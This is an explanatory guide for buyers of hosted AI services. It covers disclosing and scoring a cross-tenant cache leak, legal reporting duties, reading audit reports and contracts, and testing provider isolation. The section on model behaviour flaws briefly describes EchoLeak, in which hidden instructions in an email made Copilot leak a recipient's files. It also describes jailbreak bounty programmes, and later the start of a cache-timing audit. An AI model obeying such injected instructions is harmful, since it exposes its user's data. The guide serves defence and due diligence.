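A vulnerability disclosure tells customers what a particular flaw exposed, whether anyone exploited it and what they should do now. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, and then both publish. Two international standards describe the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as how to receive reports and what to put in a public notice. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work, from checking a report to releasing a fix. Both standards apply to online services, but common disclosure practice developed around software that customers install themselves and fits shared AI services less well.

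### From report to publication

1. Report. The finder sends the vendor the steps that trigger the flaw. For a hosted service the report should also give the time, the account and any request identifier, because the provider may change its software before anyone reads it. Gadi Evron reported the GLM-5.3 leak through Cloudflare's programme on HackerOne, a platform that receives such reports for companies and pays rewards.

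2. Acknowledgement. The vendor confirms that it has the report and names a contact. If it doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which published six SGLang flaws in July after failing to coordinate with the maintainers. Even without a patch, CERT/CC could tell operators to close unused endpoints and change an unsafe default setting.

3. Reproduction. The vendor triggers the flaw itself and works out what else it affects. Cloudflare did the first part within 25 minutes of declaring an incident. The second part took longer, and led the SGLang team to the wider class of late writes.

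4. Fix. A hosted provider can switch the faulty feature off for everyone at once, as Cloudflare did with GLM-5.3. If the flaw is in shared software, the provider also has to tell the people who maintain it, since other operators remain exposed.

5. Notice to affected customers. A company that sells installable software may not know who runs it. A hosted provider has a list of accounts and can write to them directly, before it publishes any technical detail.

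6. Publication. The vendor issues an advisory, usually with a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each flaw one identifier, so that scanners, databases and news reports all refer to the same thing.

### What changes when the provider runs the software

After a provider fixes a flaw in a hosted service, customers may still have work to do, such as replacing a password that appeared in a prompt or telling their own clients. Many providers have seen little reason to publish an advisory at that point, because advisories for installed programs are mainly meant to get people to update, and customers of a hosted service have nothing to update.

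The customer also can't discover the exposure alone. When GLM-5.3 put one company's text into another company's answer, the first company's records showed a normal request and reply. Only the second company could see the leak, and it needed Cloudflare to find out where the text came from.

CVE numbers don't fill this gap reliably, because the organisations that assign them are often the vendors themselves. Under the programme's rules of August 2024, these organisations may not refuse a number merely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. They should assign one when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess a risk, but the vendor makes that judgement first. Records for flaws in services that exist only in hosted form can carry the label "exclusively-hosted-service". Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would assign numbers to critical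 flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, and Google Cloud adopted a similar policy that November. Buyers can ask other providers whether they do the same.

The catalogue would also describe only part of an incident like Cloudflare's. A catalogue number for the SGLang bug would help other operators find it on their own machines, but a Workers AI customer would not learn from it that Cloudflare had configured too small a memory pool, or that somebody else had received the customer's text.

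### Ten things a notice should tell customers

ISO/IEC 29147 lists the usual elements of an advisory, including the affected products, a description, the impact, the remedy, credit and a revision history. Customers of a shared service need further details, especially about numbers and logs.

1. The affected product and dates. The notice should say when the exposure began, as well as when the provider discovered it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), from a company that hosts open models, says that an intruder could have watched requests on one server on 8 November. It gives no date for the start of the wider access, so readers can't tell how long the intruder was inside.

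2. The cause, in enough detail to judge the fix. LiteLLM did this well after its October supply-chain attack. According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, the project admitted that it had accidentally published a master key in May, removed the file and then failed to cancel the key. A customer can conclude that LiteLLM needs a better routine for leaked keys, which a phrase like "unauthorised access" would have hidden.

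3. The data exposed, by type. NEAR AI lists names, email addresses and some account balances, the chat histories of 18 agents, and keys belonging to two customers. It also admits that the intruder could have seen requests in its confidential mode, which is the product it sells on privacy.

4. The number of customers, and how the provider counted them. The malicious LiteLLM package had about 49,000 downloads, but one company's automated systems may download the same package many times. A leak between tenants needs two counts, one of the customers who received foreign data and one of those whose data it was.

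5. Evidence for and against exploitation. "We found no evidence" means little unless the provider also says where it looked and what misuse would have looked like.

6. How far back the logs reach. If a flaw existed for 180 days and the provider keeps logs for 30, a clean search covers one sixth of the period. The notice should then say that nobody knows what happened in the other 150 days.

7. The fix, with its date and version, and how the provider tested it.

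8. What customers must do. Notion, whose chat transcripts leaked through Fireworks, advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat. Notion also let them retrieve their own leaked data inside their workspace, so they could check what it contained. When thieves have taken keys, customers need the network addresses and times of the intrusion as well, to search their own records. Read and McCarthy noted in early November that Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack had published nothing of the kind.

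9. Credit for the finder, unless the finder prefers to stay anonymous. Public credit costs the vendor nothing and encourages the next report.

10. A timeline, including corrections. When Notion revised its dates on 12 November, it kept a link to the previous version.

A notice can cover most of this in a page. NEAR AI's takes about a minute to read.

Speed matters most when the flaw exposed credentials. The attacker behind the LiteLLM package was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins about four and a half hours after uploading it. A notice that goes through several rounds of legal review will take longer than that, so a provider should be ready to send a short warning first and explain the flaw later.

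### Severity scores

Many advisories include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage it does to the affected system. This works well for software with many separate installations, where each owner can judge how important their own copy is. It works less well for a shared service, where one installation holds data belonging to thousands of owners.

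The GLM-5.3 exposure shows the difficulty of scoring. Suppose the attacker works over the internet, needs an ordinary account, and requires neither special conditions nor help from the victim. The CVSS 3.1 score then depends on whether the scorer judges the loss of confidentiality to be low or high, and whether they judge that the flaw crosses from one security authority into another.

| Loss of confidentiality | No boundary crossed | Boundary crossed |
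|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| High | 6.5 | 7.7 |

Under the scoring system's guidance, the loss is low if the attacker can't control what information comes back. That was true of GLM-5.3, so a score of 4.3 or 5.0 would be defensible, and either counts as "medium". A scorer who considered other customers' prompts sensitive enough to rate the loss "high" could reach 7.7. The score would be the same whether 155 answers leaked or 155,000.

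Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaces the question about boundaries with separate ratings for the flawed system and for other systems the flaw affects. It also has an optional label for systems that hold many people's valuable data in one place, but the label doesn't change the score. A provider should therefore state next to the score how many tenants the flaw could reach, whether an attacker could choose the victim, and whether the victim could have noticed. Flaws that let a tenant choose whose data to read deserve the fastest response, whatever their score.

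### How well Cloudflare handled the GLM-5.3 exposure

Cloudflare's technical response was fast. It had a corrected version of the model running within a day of Evron's report.

Cloudflare's public communication on 9 September was poor. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of the status entry, shows an incident rated "minor" in which customers might see errors when using GLM-5.3. The entry was narrowly accurate, since any call to the withdrawn model would have returned an error, but it did not mention that Cloudflare had withdrawn the model in response to a data leak it had already reproduced. A customer who read the entry would have concluded that a model was unavailable for an afternoon.

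Cloudflare's full account of 26 October is much better, and its title includes "Cross-request KV cache exposure". The table compares it with the bulletin that Fireworks updated on 9 November, as Greig and 杨 reported it. Some of the difference arises because the Fireworks bulletin concerns a break-in, which raises harder questions than a software fault.

| Point | Cloudflare, 26 October | Fireworks, 9 November |
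|---|---|---|
| Product and dates | Good: one model, 27 August to 9 September | Fair: two break-ins with dates, across several products |
| Cause | Good: explains both the memory pool and the engine's bug, and admits knowing of the mismatch before launch | Weak: stolen internal credentials, then a supplier's cloud, but not how the thief got the credentials |
| Data exposed | Fair: text from other customers' recent requests | Good: lists billing records, secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished weights, and rules out card numbers |
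| Numbers | Good on answers (155), weaker on whose data they held | Poor: a "limited number of customer accounts" |
| Exploitation | Good: no sign of it, and the requests fit normal use | Good: blames a known criminal group |
| Fix | Good: larger pool, patched engine, new checks before launch | Fair: replaced credentials, tighter networks, some features switched off |
| Notice to affected customers | Not mentioned | Says that it notified all of them |
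| First public word about customers' data | 48 days after the report | 3 days after discovery, though the first bulletin covered only stored secrets |

Fireworks was vaguer about almost everything an engineer would want to know, but it did better on the point that matters most to a victim. Its first bulletin was early but incomplete, and an update a month later added whole categories of data. Publishing early and adding details later is acceptable if the vendor says plainly in the first bulletin that the investigation is unfinished.

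Both Digital Matters and KIberblick point out that Cloudflare did not say in its post whether it had told the affected customers. It may have told them privately. If so, a single sentence saying this in the post would have reassured everyone who had used the model and heard nothing.

Cloudflare may have had difficulty identifying the people whose text leaked. The 155 recipients are easy to find, because each had sent an extremely long prompt and the service counts tokens for billing. But the leaked text came from requests that the same machines had handled shortly before. Without stored prompts, Cloudflare might have been unable to tell exactly whose text appeared in which answer. It could still have warned everyone who used GLM-5.3 in those 13 days, although this would have alarmed many people whose data never leaked.

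There is a good argument for delaying the technical account. The bug was in SGLang, which many other companies run, and sending a prompt that was too long was enough to trigger it. If Cloudflare had explained this on 9 September, anyone with an account at another provider could have tried it the same evening. Cloudflare and the SGLang team published together a week after the release that Cloudflare recommends, which gave operators some time to install it. A few fixes were still unfinished when they published. The SGLang team also listed temporary settings for operators that could not yet move off version 0.5.19 or 0.5.20.

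This argument doesn't justify telling customers nothing. The vendor could have told them privately, without mentioning long prompts or SGLang, that GLM-5.3 had exposed some request text to other customers since 27 August, that the fault was fixed, and that they should replace any credentials they had sent. NEAR AI disclosed a similar level of detail. Its notice appeared one day after the intruder could have observed requests, and it described the exposed data without explaining how to exploit the SGLang flaw.

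Warning customers was riskier for Cloudflare than for NEAR AI, whose intruder already knew about the flaw. Nobody appears to have exploited Cloudflare's flaw. A warning to thousands of accounts could have prompted an attacker to look for the cause, and a user's report of garbled SGLang output had been public since 6 July. Even so, that risk was modest compared with leaving customers unaware for almost seven weeks that a password in a prompt might have reached a stranger. Cloudflare handled the repair and the final explanation very well but notified customers poorly, unless it wrote to them privately in September.

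### Flaws in model behaviour

The CVE system suits flaws that someone can locate in a particular version and remove, but many flaws in a model's behaviour don't fit that description. For example, a prompt injection may work in six out of ten attempts, affect several companies' models, and stop working after an unannounced update. The developer may lower the success rate with further training but never bring it to zero, so no version fixes the flaw.

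CVE still works when the behaviour breaks a clear security boundary in a product. In June 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, an attack on its Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak data from the recipient's files, without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published the CVE number even though customers had nothing to install. A model that gives dangerous chemical advice would be hard to describe in a CVE record, because it exposes nobody's data and crosses no boundary between accounts.

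*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a separate reporting system. A finder would submit a standard AI flaw report that states the system and version, the session and time, the policy the model broke, and how severe and common the problem is. The proposal also includes a coordination centre, because the same attack often works on several companies' models and a finder may not know whom to tell. If the behaviour varies between attempts, the report would need to give the number of attempts and successes, as a red-team result would.

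Researchers also need protection from the companies they test. Most providers' terms of use forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so researchers who try risk losing their accounts or being sued. In a 2024 paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to offer two "safe harbours" to people who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. The legal safe harbour is a commitment not to sue them, and the technical one protects their accounts from being suspended for the testing.

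US law only partly protects researchers. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer-crime statute, but companies can still sue. It is also unclear whether testing for biased or harmful answers counts as security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such tests from the ban on bypassing technical protections.

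Reward programmes have widened, though they still treat security and behaviour separately:

- OpenAI has run a security programme since April 2023, and in March 2026 it added one for safety flaws, including prompt injections that hijack a user's agent. Ordinary jailbreaks remain outside.
- Anthropic takes reports of security flaws and has run a separate programme since 2024 for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that defeat its safeguards across many topics.
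- Google opened a programme for AI products in October 2025. It pays when an attack makes a product take an unwanted action or send out a user's data. It does not pay for jailbreaks that only produce bad text in the attacker's own session.
- Microsoft pays for flaws in Copilot, and in December 2025 it extended its rewards to critical flaws in all its online services, including those caused by other companies' code.

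A leak between tenants belongs in the security programme at any of these companies. Microsoft's extension is especially relevant to shared AI services because faults like Cloudflare's often begin in an open-source engine that the provider did not write. A buyer should check that a provider's current scope allows researchers to test isolation between two of their own accounts. Some programmes ban automated or high-volume testing, which would rule out most attempts to find faults that appear only under load.

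### Legal reporting duties

Several laws require providers to report incidents, but these laws differ a good deal in how they treat hosted services.

| Law | Applies from | Who reports, and when | Hosted AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | 25 May 2018 | The organisation responsible for the data tells the regulator within 72 hours; its suppliers tell it "without undue delay" | Covered whenever personal data is involved |
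| NIS2, the EU's network-security directive | 18 October 2024, through national laws | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month | Covers cloud and data-centre providers, and most AI services that fit the definition of a cloud service |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Early warning of an exploited flaw or severe incident in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Leaves out pure online services but includes the cloud part of a product that depends on it |
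| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 for the most capable general models | The model's developer reports serious incidents without undue delay | Binds the developer, not a company that merely hosts the model |
| US securities rules | 18 December 2023 for most companies | A listed company reports within four business days of deciding that an incident is material | Covered, including incidents at a supplier |

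GDPR is the most useful of these to a customer of a shared service. A business that sends its clients' details to a model is usually the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, and the AI provider is its processor. If any of the 155 leaked answers included personal data covered by GDPR, Cloudflare had to tell the customers it came from without undue delay, regardless of what it said publicly. Those customers then had to report the leak to the regulator within 72 hours, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

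NIS2 may not have applied to the GLM-5.3 leak. The detailed rules for cloud providers treat a loss of confidentiality as significant if the cause looks malicious, or if it affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million of them. An accident affecting 155 answers would probably fall below both thresholds. If an intruder had stolen the same text, the loss would count as significant however few customers the text came from.

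The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products. It covers a coding program that runs on a developer's computer and the maker's own servers that the program sends its work to. It generally doesn't cover a model that customers reach only through a web interface, and the full manufacturer's duties don't apply to an open-source engine that its maintainers supply outside any business. This leaves a gap, because a bug in the engine can affect every hosted service built on it, yet neither the engine's volunteers nor the services have a duty under this law.

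The AI Act's reporting duty applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for models that pose "systemic risk" under the law. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which these developers can use to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights. A separate duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It was originally due to start in August 2026, but a reform package proposed in November 2025 moves most of the rules for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

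US securities rules protect investors, so whether a company must report an incident depends on whether it matters to the company's value. A leak of 155 answers would hardly be material for a company of Cloudflare's size. A breach at a small supplier could be material for a large listed customer, which would then have to report it even though it happened on the supplier's machines.

The laws work slowly when data passes through several companies. Fireworks detected the later of its two break-ins on 24 October. According to Notion's timeline, Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, learned on 6 November that customer data might be involved, and wrote to its customers on 9 November. European regulators generally count the 72 hours from when the controller learns of the breach, so a European company using Notion could have reported as late as 12 November, 19 days after Fireworks detected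 the break-in, and still met the deadline.

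## Reading certificates, audit reports and contracts

A buyer who asks about security usually receives certificates, audit reports, a completed questionnaire and a letter summarizing a penetration test. These documents are useful evidence of how a vendor manages security, but much weaker evidence that one customer's text can't reach another customer. Most also cover only certain products and suppliers, and a period that has already ended.

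### What each document covers

Buyers most often receive a SOC 2 report. For this report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls (the measures it uses to manage risk) under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a Type 1 report, the accountants give an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) explains that the company's management chooses the services, categories of control and period to examine.

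| Document | Who examines what | Period | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Accountants check the design of controls | One date | That anyone followed the controls afterwards |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Accountants test samples of the controls at work | Usually 6 to 12 months, already past | That the software is free of flaws, or that management listed every control it needs |
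| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body audits how the company manages information security | Three years, with yearly checks | That a particular product is secure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body audits how the company manages its AI work | Three years, with yearly checks | That a model is safe or tenants are separate |
| FedRAMP | The US government reviews a cloud service, usually with an independent assessor's results | A recent assessment, then yearly ones | That the ordinary commercial version meets the same rules |
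| Cloud Security Alliance's AI questionnaire | The provider answers questions about itself | The date of the answers | That the answers are true |
| Penetration-test letter | A security firm attacks an agreed list of systems and summarises the results | Usually days or weeks | Anything about systems not on the list |

An ISO 27001 certificate is only a page or two long, so the buyer should also ask for the statement of applicability, which shows which of the standard's 93 controls the company applies and why it leaves out the rest. Anthropic lists its ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports for its commercial products and covers its consumer products on a separate page. If an employee pastes a contract into a personal Claude account, that use may therefore not be covered by any of the documents the employer's security team has read.

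FedRAMP certificates vary considerably in strength. Under rules FedRAMP (2026) introduced in June, a provider can obtain the lowest class, A, using a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months. Classes B to D require an independent assessment completed within the previous three months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that Classes B to D replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and that certification is separate from the approval each agency gives for its own use.

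### Whether any of them tests the cache

None of these documents should be taken as evidence that someone has tested an inference engine for leaks between tenants. Most of the standards contain general requirements on access or separation, and the provider and the assessor decide whether these cover GPU memory.

The most relevant requirement is SC-4 in NIST's catalogue of controls, which FedRAMP's "Rev5" path uses. SC-4 requires providers to prevent "unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources". The GLM-5.3 leak was a failure of this kind. NIST includes SC-4 in its moderate and high baselines. However, NIST's explanation of the control excludes timing channels, so a provider could satisfy SC-4 and still let tenants detect each other's cache hits. NIST has a separate control for analysing such channels, SC-31, but does not include it in any baseline.

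OpenAI took FedRAMP's newer "20x" path, which assesses security outcomes instead of going through that catalogue. A buyer would have to ask whether the assessor looked at leftover data in processor memory. FedRAMP credited ChatGPT Enterprise with guaranteeing "data separation and protection", but it did so in a list of services it had chosen for priority review, so this is not a test result.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has 247 control objectives for AI services, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Its *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) lets providers assess themselves against such controls. For a higher rating, the alliance requires an ISO 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that has passed its "Valid-AI-ted" check. That check uses a language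 model to grade the written answers, so it can detect vague answers but can't detect whether a server is leaking data.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, has a rule that seems closer to the problem. myctrl.tools' *Prevent cross-customer data exposure* reproduces the rule, with a yearly check. It applies when a provider combines data from several customers, and one of the listed forms of evidence is a consent clause in the contract, so an assessor could pass a provider without looking at the cache.

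SOC 2 reports may be the easiest of these to improve, because the accountants test whatever controls management puts in the description. Buyers can ask the provider to add a control to the next report, such as "the engine refuses to read cache pages that prefill has not filled".

### Reading a SOC 2 report in order

1. **Scope.** The buyer should find the exact name of the product it uses. It should also check the categories, of which SOC 2 has five. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's 2026 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It leaves out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete and accurate. The answers that GLM-5.3 built from other people's prompts would have been failures of processing integrity as well as confidentiality.

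2. **System description.** Management writes this part. If it describes databases and office laptops but never mentions inference servers, caches or agent sandboxes, the accountants probably did not examine them. The description must also disclose certain security incidents, as Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) notes. A buyer who knows of an incident during the period can check whether it appears, and ask why if it doesn't.

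3. **Dates.** A product launched after the period ended can't have been tested. The buyer should also compare the dates with those of the previous report. OpenAI's last two run from January to June 2025 and from July 2025 to June 2026, so there is no gap between them.

4. **Suppliers left out.** The Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that management may include a supplier's controls or leave them out, which accountants call a "carve-out". If the computing cloud is carved out, the report only lists what the provider assumes the cloud does. The buyer then needs the cloud's own report.

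5. **Duties placed on the customer.** These appear under "complementary user entity controls". They might require the customer to remove former employees' accounts or replace keys regularly. The accountants assume that the customer does this, so their conclusions may not hold for one that doesn't.

6. **Exceptions.** These are tests that a control failed, such as two former employees out of 25 who still had access after the deadline. A report can contain exceptions and still have a clean opinion. A "qualified" opinion means that at least one problem was serious enough for the accountants to limit their conclusion. Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports* (2025) suggests asking whether they also tested the fix. A control can also go untested because nothing triggered it, as Compass IT Compliance's *How to Read a SOC 2 Report* points out. Samples are small, too. If all 25 cases in a random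 sample pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

7. **The gap since the period ended.** OpenAI's latest period ended on 30 June 2026, 158 days before 5 December. A report with those dates contains no evidence about the October break-ins or any changes made in response. Providers often cover the gap with a bridge letter, which usually states that nothing important has changed. Management signs this letter and the accountants don't check it.

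The buyer should also look up the accounting firm. In March 2026, IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* reported an anonymous whistleblower's claims about Delve, which sells compliance software. The whistleblower alleged that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, and that hundreds of companies might be relying on such reports. Delve denies the claims and says that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name.

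Mass-produced reports are a problem beyond Delve, even if the claims about it are false. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an auditor describes firms whose reports are identical except for the client's logo. In May the AICPA told the reviewers who inspect accounting firms to watch for this, often by comparing about five of a firm's reports. A buyer with several vendors can make the same comparison. If the reports for a payroll company and an AI host describe the same risks and tests, at least one report probably doesn't fit the company it covers.

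### When the certificate covers a different product

Suppose an insurer wants to buy an agent that reads claims files, runs code to compare repair estimates and updates the claims system. The vendor sends a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026. The insurer reads it and finds the following:

- The scope lists the vendor's chat product and its API, the interface that other programs use. The agent came out in September 2026.
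- The description covers servers at Amazon. The agent runs its code on machines that the vendor has rented from a smaller computing cloud since August.
- The report carves out Amazon and doesn't mention the smaller cloud.
- A bridge letter from October says that there have been no material changes to "the system described in the report". This is true, because the agent was never part of that system.

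All of these documents may be accurate, and some of the evidence still applies. If the same staff and login service support both products, the tests of background checks and account management are relevant to the agent. But nobody has examined the sandboxes, the smaller cloud or the agent's access to the claims system, where a break-in could do the most damage.

The insurer should ask which of the audited controls apply to the agent and when the agent will enter the scope of the audit. It also needs the smaller cloud's own report, covering the right service and data centre, and the results of an isolation test on the sandboxes. Until it has these, it could run the agent on invented claims or give it read-only access to a few real ones.

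OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* states that the company's Atlas browser, which includes an agent, is outside its SOC 2 and ISO assessments. Atlas also produces no logs for OpenAI's compliance interface, and the company's usual retention and deletion terms may not cover some of its data. OpenAI advises against using it with regulated or confidential data. Atlas is off by default for Enterprise customers but on for Business customers. Business customers could therefore start using an uncertified product without anyone having decided to.

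Buyers need to take the same care with FedRAMP. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate versions of the company's products with fewer features. API requests must go to a government address, so an agency that uses the ordinary address is not using the certified service.

### Turning sales claims into questions

Sales claims are often too vague to be false, so a buyer learns more by asking about particular features and settings, then requesting evidence for each answer.

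| Claim | Questions to ask | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero data retention" | Which products and features does it cover? Does it include caches, uploaded files, agent memory, safety checks and suppliers' copies? Is it active on our account? | A contract clause that names the features, written confirmation for the account, and a list of every place that stores our data and for how long |
| "Your data is isolated" | From other organisations, from other users of our account, or from the provider's staff? Does the login decide who shares a cache? Who shares our processors, disks and search index? | A diagram of the shared components, the engine's version and settings, and results from a test with two customer accounts |
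| "Enterprise-grade" | Which security features come with our plan, and which cost extra? Does the new agent have them too? | A feature list in the contract, and a demonstration on the buyer's own account |
| "We don't train on your data" | Does this include feedback, safety classifiers and suppliers? Does it depend on a setting? | A contract clause that covers all of these |
| "SOC 2 compliant" | Which type, products and period? Who signed the report, and was the opinion qualified? | The full report |

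The last claim is a minor warning sign because accountants never use the word "compliance" in a SOC 2 examination, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

### Retention terms and their exceptions

The table compares three providers' terms for business use of their models through an API. Most of the details below are from terms published in 2025. Providers change these terms often, so a buyer should save a dated copy of the current version when it signs.

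| Provider | Usual terms | Zero retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | For API customers that OpenAI approves | Uploaded files and some stored conversations last until the customer deletes them; OpenAI may keep images flagged as child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic | Deletes prompts and answers within 30 days | By agreement | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 require 30-day retention; text flagged for breaking the rules can stay for up to two years |
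| Google Vertex AI | Caches data in memory for up to 24 hours and may log prompts to investigate abuse | The customer must turn off caching and obtain an exemption from abuse logging | Answers that use Google Search involve storing the prompt and answer for 30 days |

The exceptions matter more than the differences between the usual terms. A company that negotiates zero retention and then turns on web search, or uploads its contracts as files, may lose that protection for its most sensitive material.

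Courts can override a provider's deletion promise. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API data that it would normally have deleted. The duty to keep new data lasted until late September. ChatGPT Enterprise and API customers with zero retention were exempt. OpenAI had nothing to preserve for those API customers, which is a good reason to get zero retention where it is available.

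Zero retention does not prevent leaks like the one with GLM-5.3, because a provider that keeps no logs can still leave old KV cache contents in memory.

### Contract terms that matter

A certificate describes the past, while a contract can oblige the provider to do something in the future. These are the most important terms for a shared AI service:

- **Notice of incidents.** The contract should set a deadline, such as 48 hours, and start the clock when the provider suspects that customer data is involved. "Without undue delay" leaves too much room for argument. After Fireworks detected its second break-in, 16 days passed before Notion wrote to its customers. With a 48-hour limit at each company, they could have heard within four days.
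- **Changes of subprocessor.** The buyer needs notice, perhaps 30 days, and the right to object or leave without a penalty. The notice should say which product the supplier serves. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic sub-processors* shows that some of Anthropic's suppliers serve only particular products, so a bare list of names isn't enough.
- **Audit and testing.** The buyer should be able to read full audit reports and test isolation between two of its own accounts. Written permission matters because many providers' ordinary terms forbid such tests.
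- **Logs.** After a theft, the customer needs the time, network address, key and request identifier for each call. The contract should say how long the provider keeps these and how quickly it hands them over. None of them requires storing the text of prompts.
- **Deletion.** The clause should cover files, search indexes, agent memory, fine-tuned models and suppliers' copies, and give a date by which backups expire.
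- **Liability.** Many contracts limit damages to a year's fees. If a customer pays $24,000 a year and a breach costs it $500,000, the provider would owe less than 5% of the loss. A higher limit for data breaches is often the hardest term to win. The contract should also say who pays for model use if thieves take the customer's key from the provider.

### What DORA requires of financial firms

Banks, insurers and most other financial companies in the EU must obtain many of these terms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Each of their contracts for technology services must state where the provider handles data and how they can get it back. The provider must also help during an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance.

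The rules are stricter if the service supports a "critical or important" function, such as paying claims. The firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator must then have unrestricted rights to inspect the provider. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the firm and the provider may agree on another way to check. This exception is likely to matter for shared AI services, because an auditor with access to processor memory might see other tenants' prompts. The auditor could instead watch the provider run a test with two invented customers.

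DORA also limits how far a firm can rely on certificates. Detailed rules from 2024 allow firms to use them and to share the cost of an audit with other customers, but for critical functions firms cannot rely on certificates or shared audits alone over time. They must check that the certificate covers the systems they use, and their contract must give them the right to request a wider scope.

Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm must also consider whether it would depend too heavily on one provider or on several closely connected ones. Suppose a bank uses Claude through Amazon for customer service and an open model on Amazon's servers for fraud checks. The models come from different developers, but a failure at Amazon could stop both. DORA allows this and sets no minimum number of suppliers, but the bank has to weigh the alternatives, record the contracts in a register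 and have a workable plan for leaving.

EU supervisors also oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that buys a model directly from OpenAI or Anthropic can't assume that the supervisors are checking that company.

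### Buyers too small to negotiate

Reading the documents can still help a firm with twelve employees that pays by credit card, but the list of contract terms is less useful to it. A large provider won't rewrite its contract for such a customer or admit its auditor, and the customer will usually have to accept the limit on liability.

A small firm can check an assessment's scope in a few minutes, without negotiating. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows that only two of the three assessments covering ChatGPT Enterprise also cover ChatGPT Business. The firm can also choose between providers' standard terms, turn off features that fall outside those terms and avoid uploading its most sensitive files.

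Customers get some rights without negotiating for them. If a firm subject to GDPR uses a provider to process personal data on its behalf, the contract must cover audits, deletion and changes of subprocessor, however small the firm is. The provider will normally offer an audit report before it agrees to an on-site visit.

Small buyers may also have more influence over the software company that connects them to a model. A vendor with 40 clients has good reason to answer one of them, and it can usually change its cache settings, retention and access to mailboxes. Clients could agree on a short list of questions through a trade association, so the vendor has to answer them only once. If the vendor still won't say whether its clients share a cache or a document index, a small firm should assume they do and decide what to send on that basis.

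## Testing a hosted service from the customer's side

A buyer can check some of a provider's claims with two accounts and invented data, often for less than a few hundred dollars. It can test whether two customers share a prompt cache, whether someone uses the secrets it plants in prompts, and whether a document search returns another account's files. A clear leak in a careful test is strong evidence of a problem, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety, because the conditions for a leak may not have arisen during the test.

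### Permission and preparation

Sending prompts and reading the returned token counts is ordinary use of a service. Trying to reach another account goes beyond that, and many providers' terms forbid it even if the tester owns both accounts, so the buyer should get written permission first. A buyer that uses a gateway also needs the model provider's permission, because the gateway's operator can't authorise tests of another company's machines.

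The provider's permission should specify the accounts, the kinds of test, the highest request rate and a contact who can stop the test. It should also specify what the buyer does if someone else's data appears. The sensible rule is to stop, save the time and request identifier, report the leak and not try to see more. For tests with planted secrets, the permission should leave the dates open, since a provider that knows when a test will run could handle those requests more carefully than usual.

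The two accounts must be separate tenants, each with its own organisation and billing. OpenAI lets users within one organisation share a cache, so a test with two colleagues' logins could find sharing that OpenAI openly allows. All the text should be invented, including names and account numbers, so that a leak harms nobody.

### Timing requests from two accounts

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, designed a timing audit that needs no help from the provider. With two accounts, A and B, it works like this:

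1. B sends 5,000 random letters separated by spaces and asks for an answer of one token, so that the total response time is the time to first token. Nobody has sent this text before, so the request should miss the cache.
2. A sends a different random prompt up to 25 times in a row, to get copies onto several of the provider's servers.
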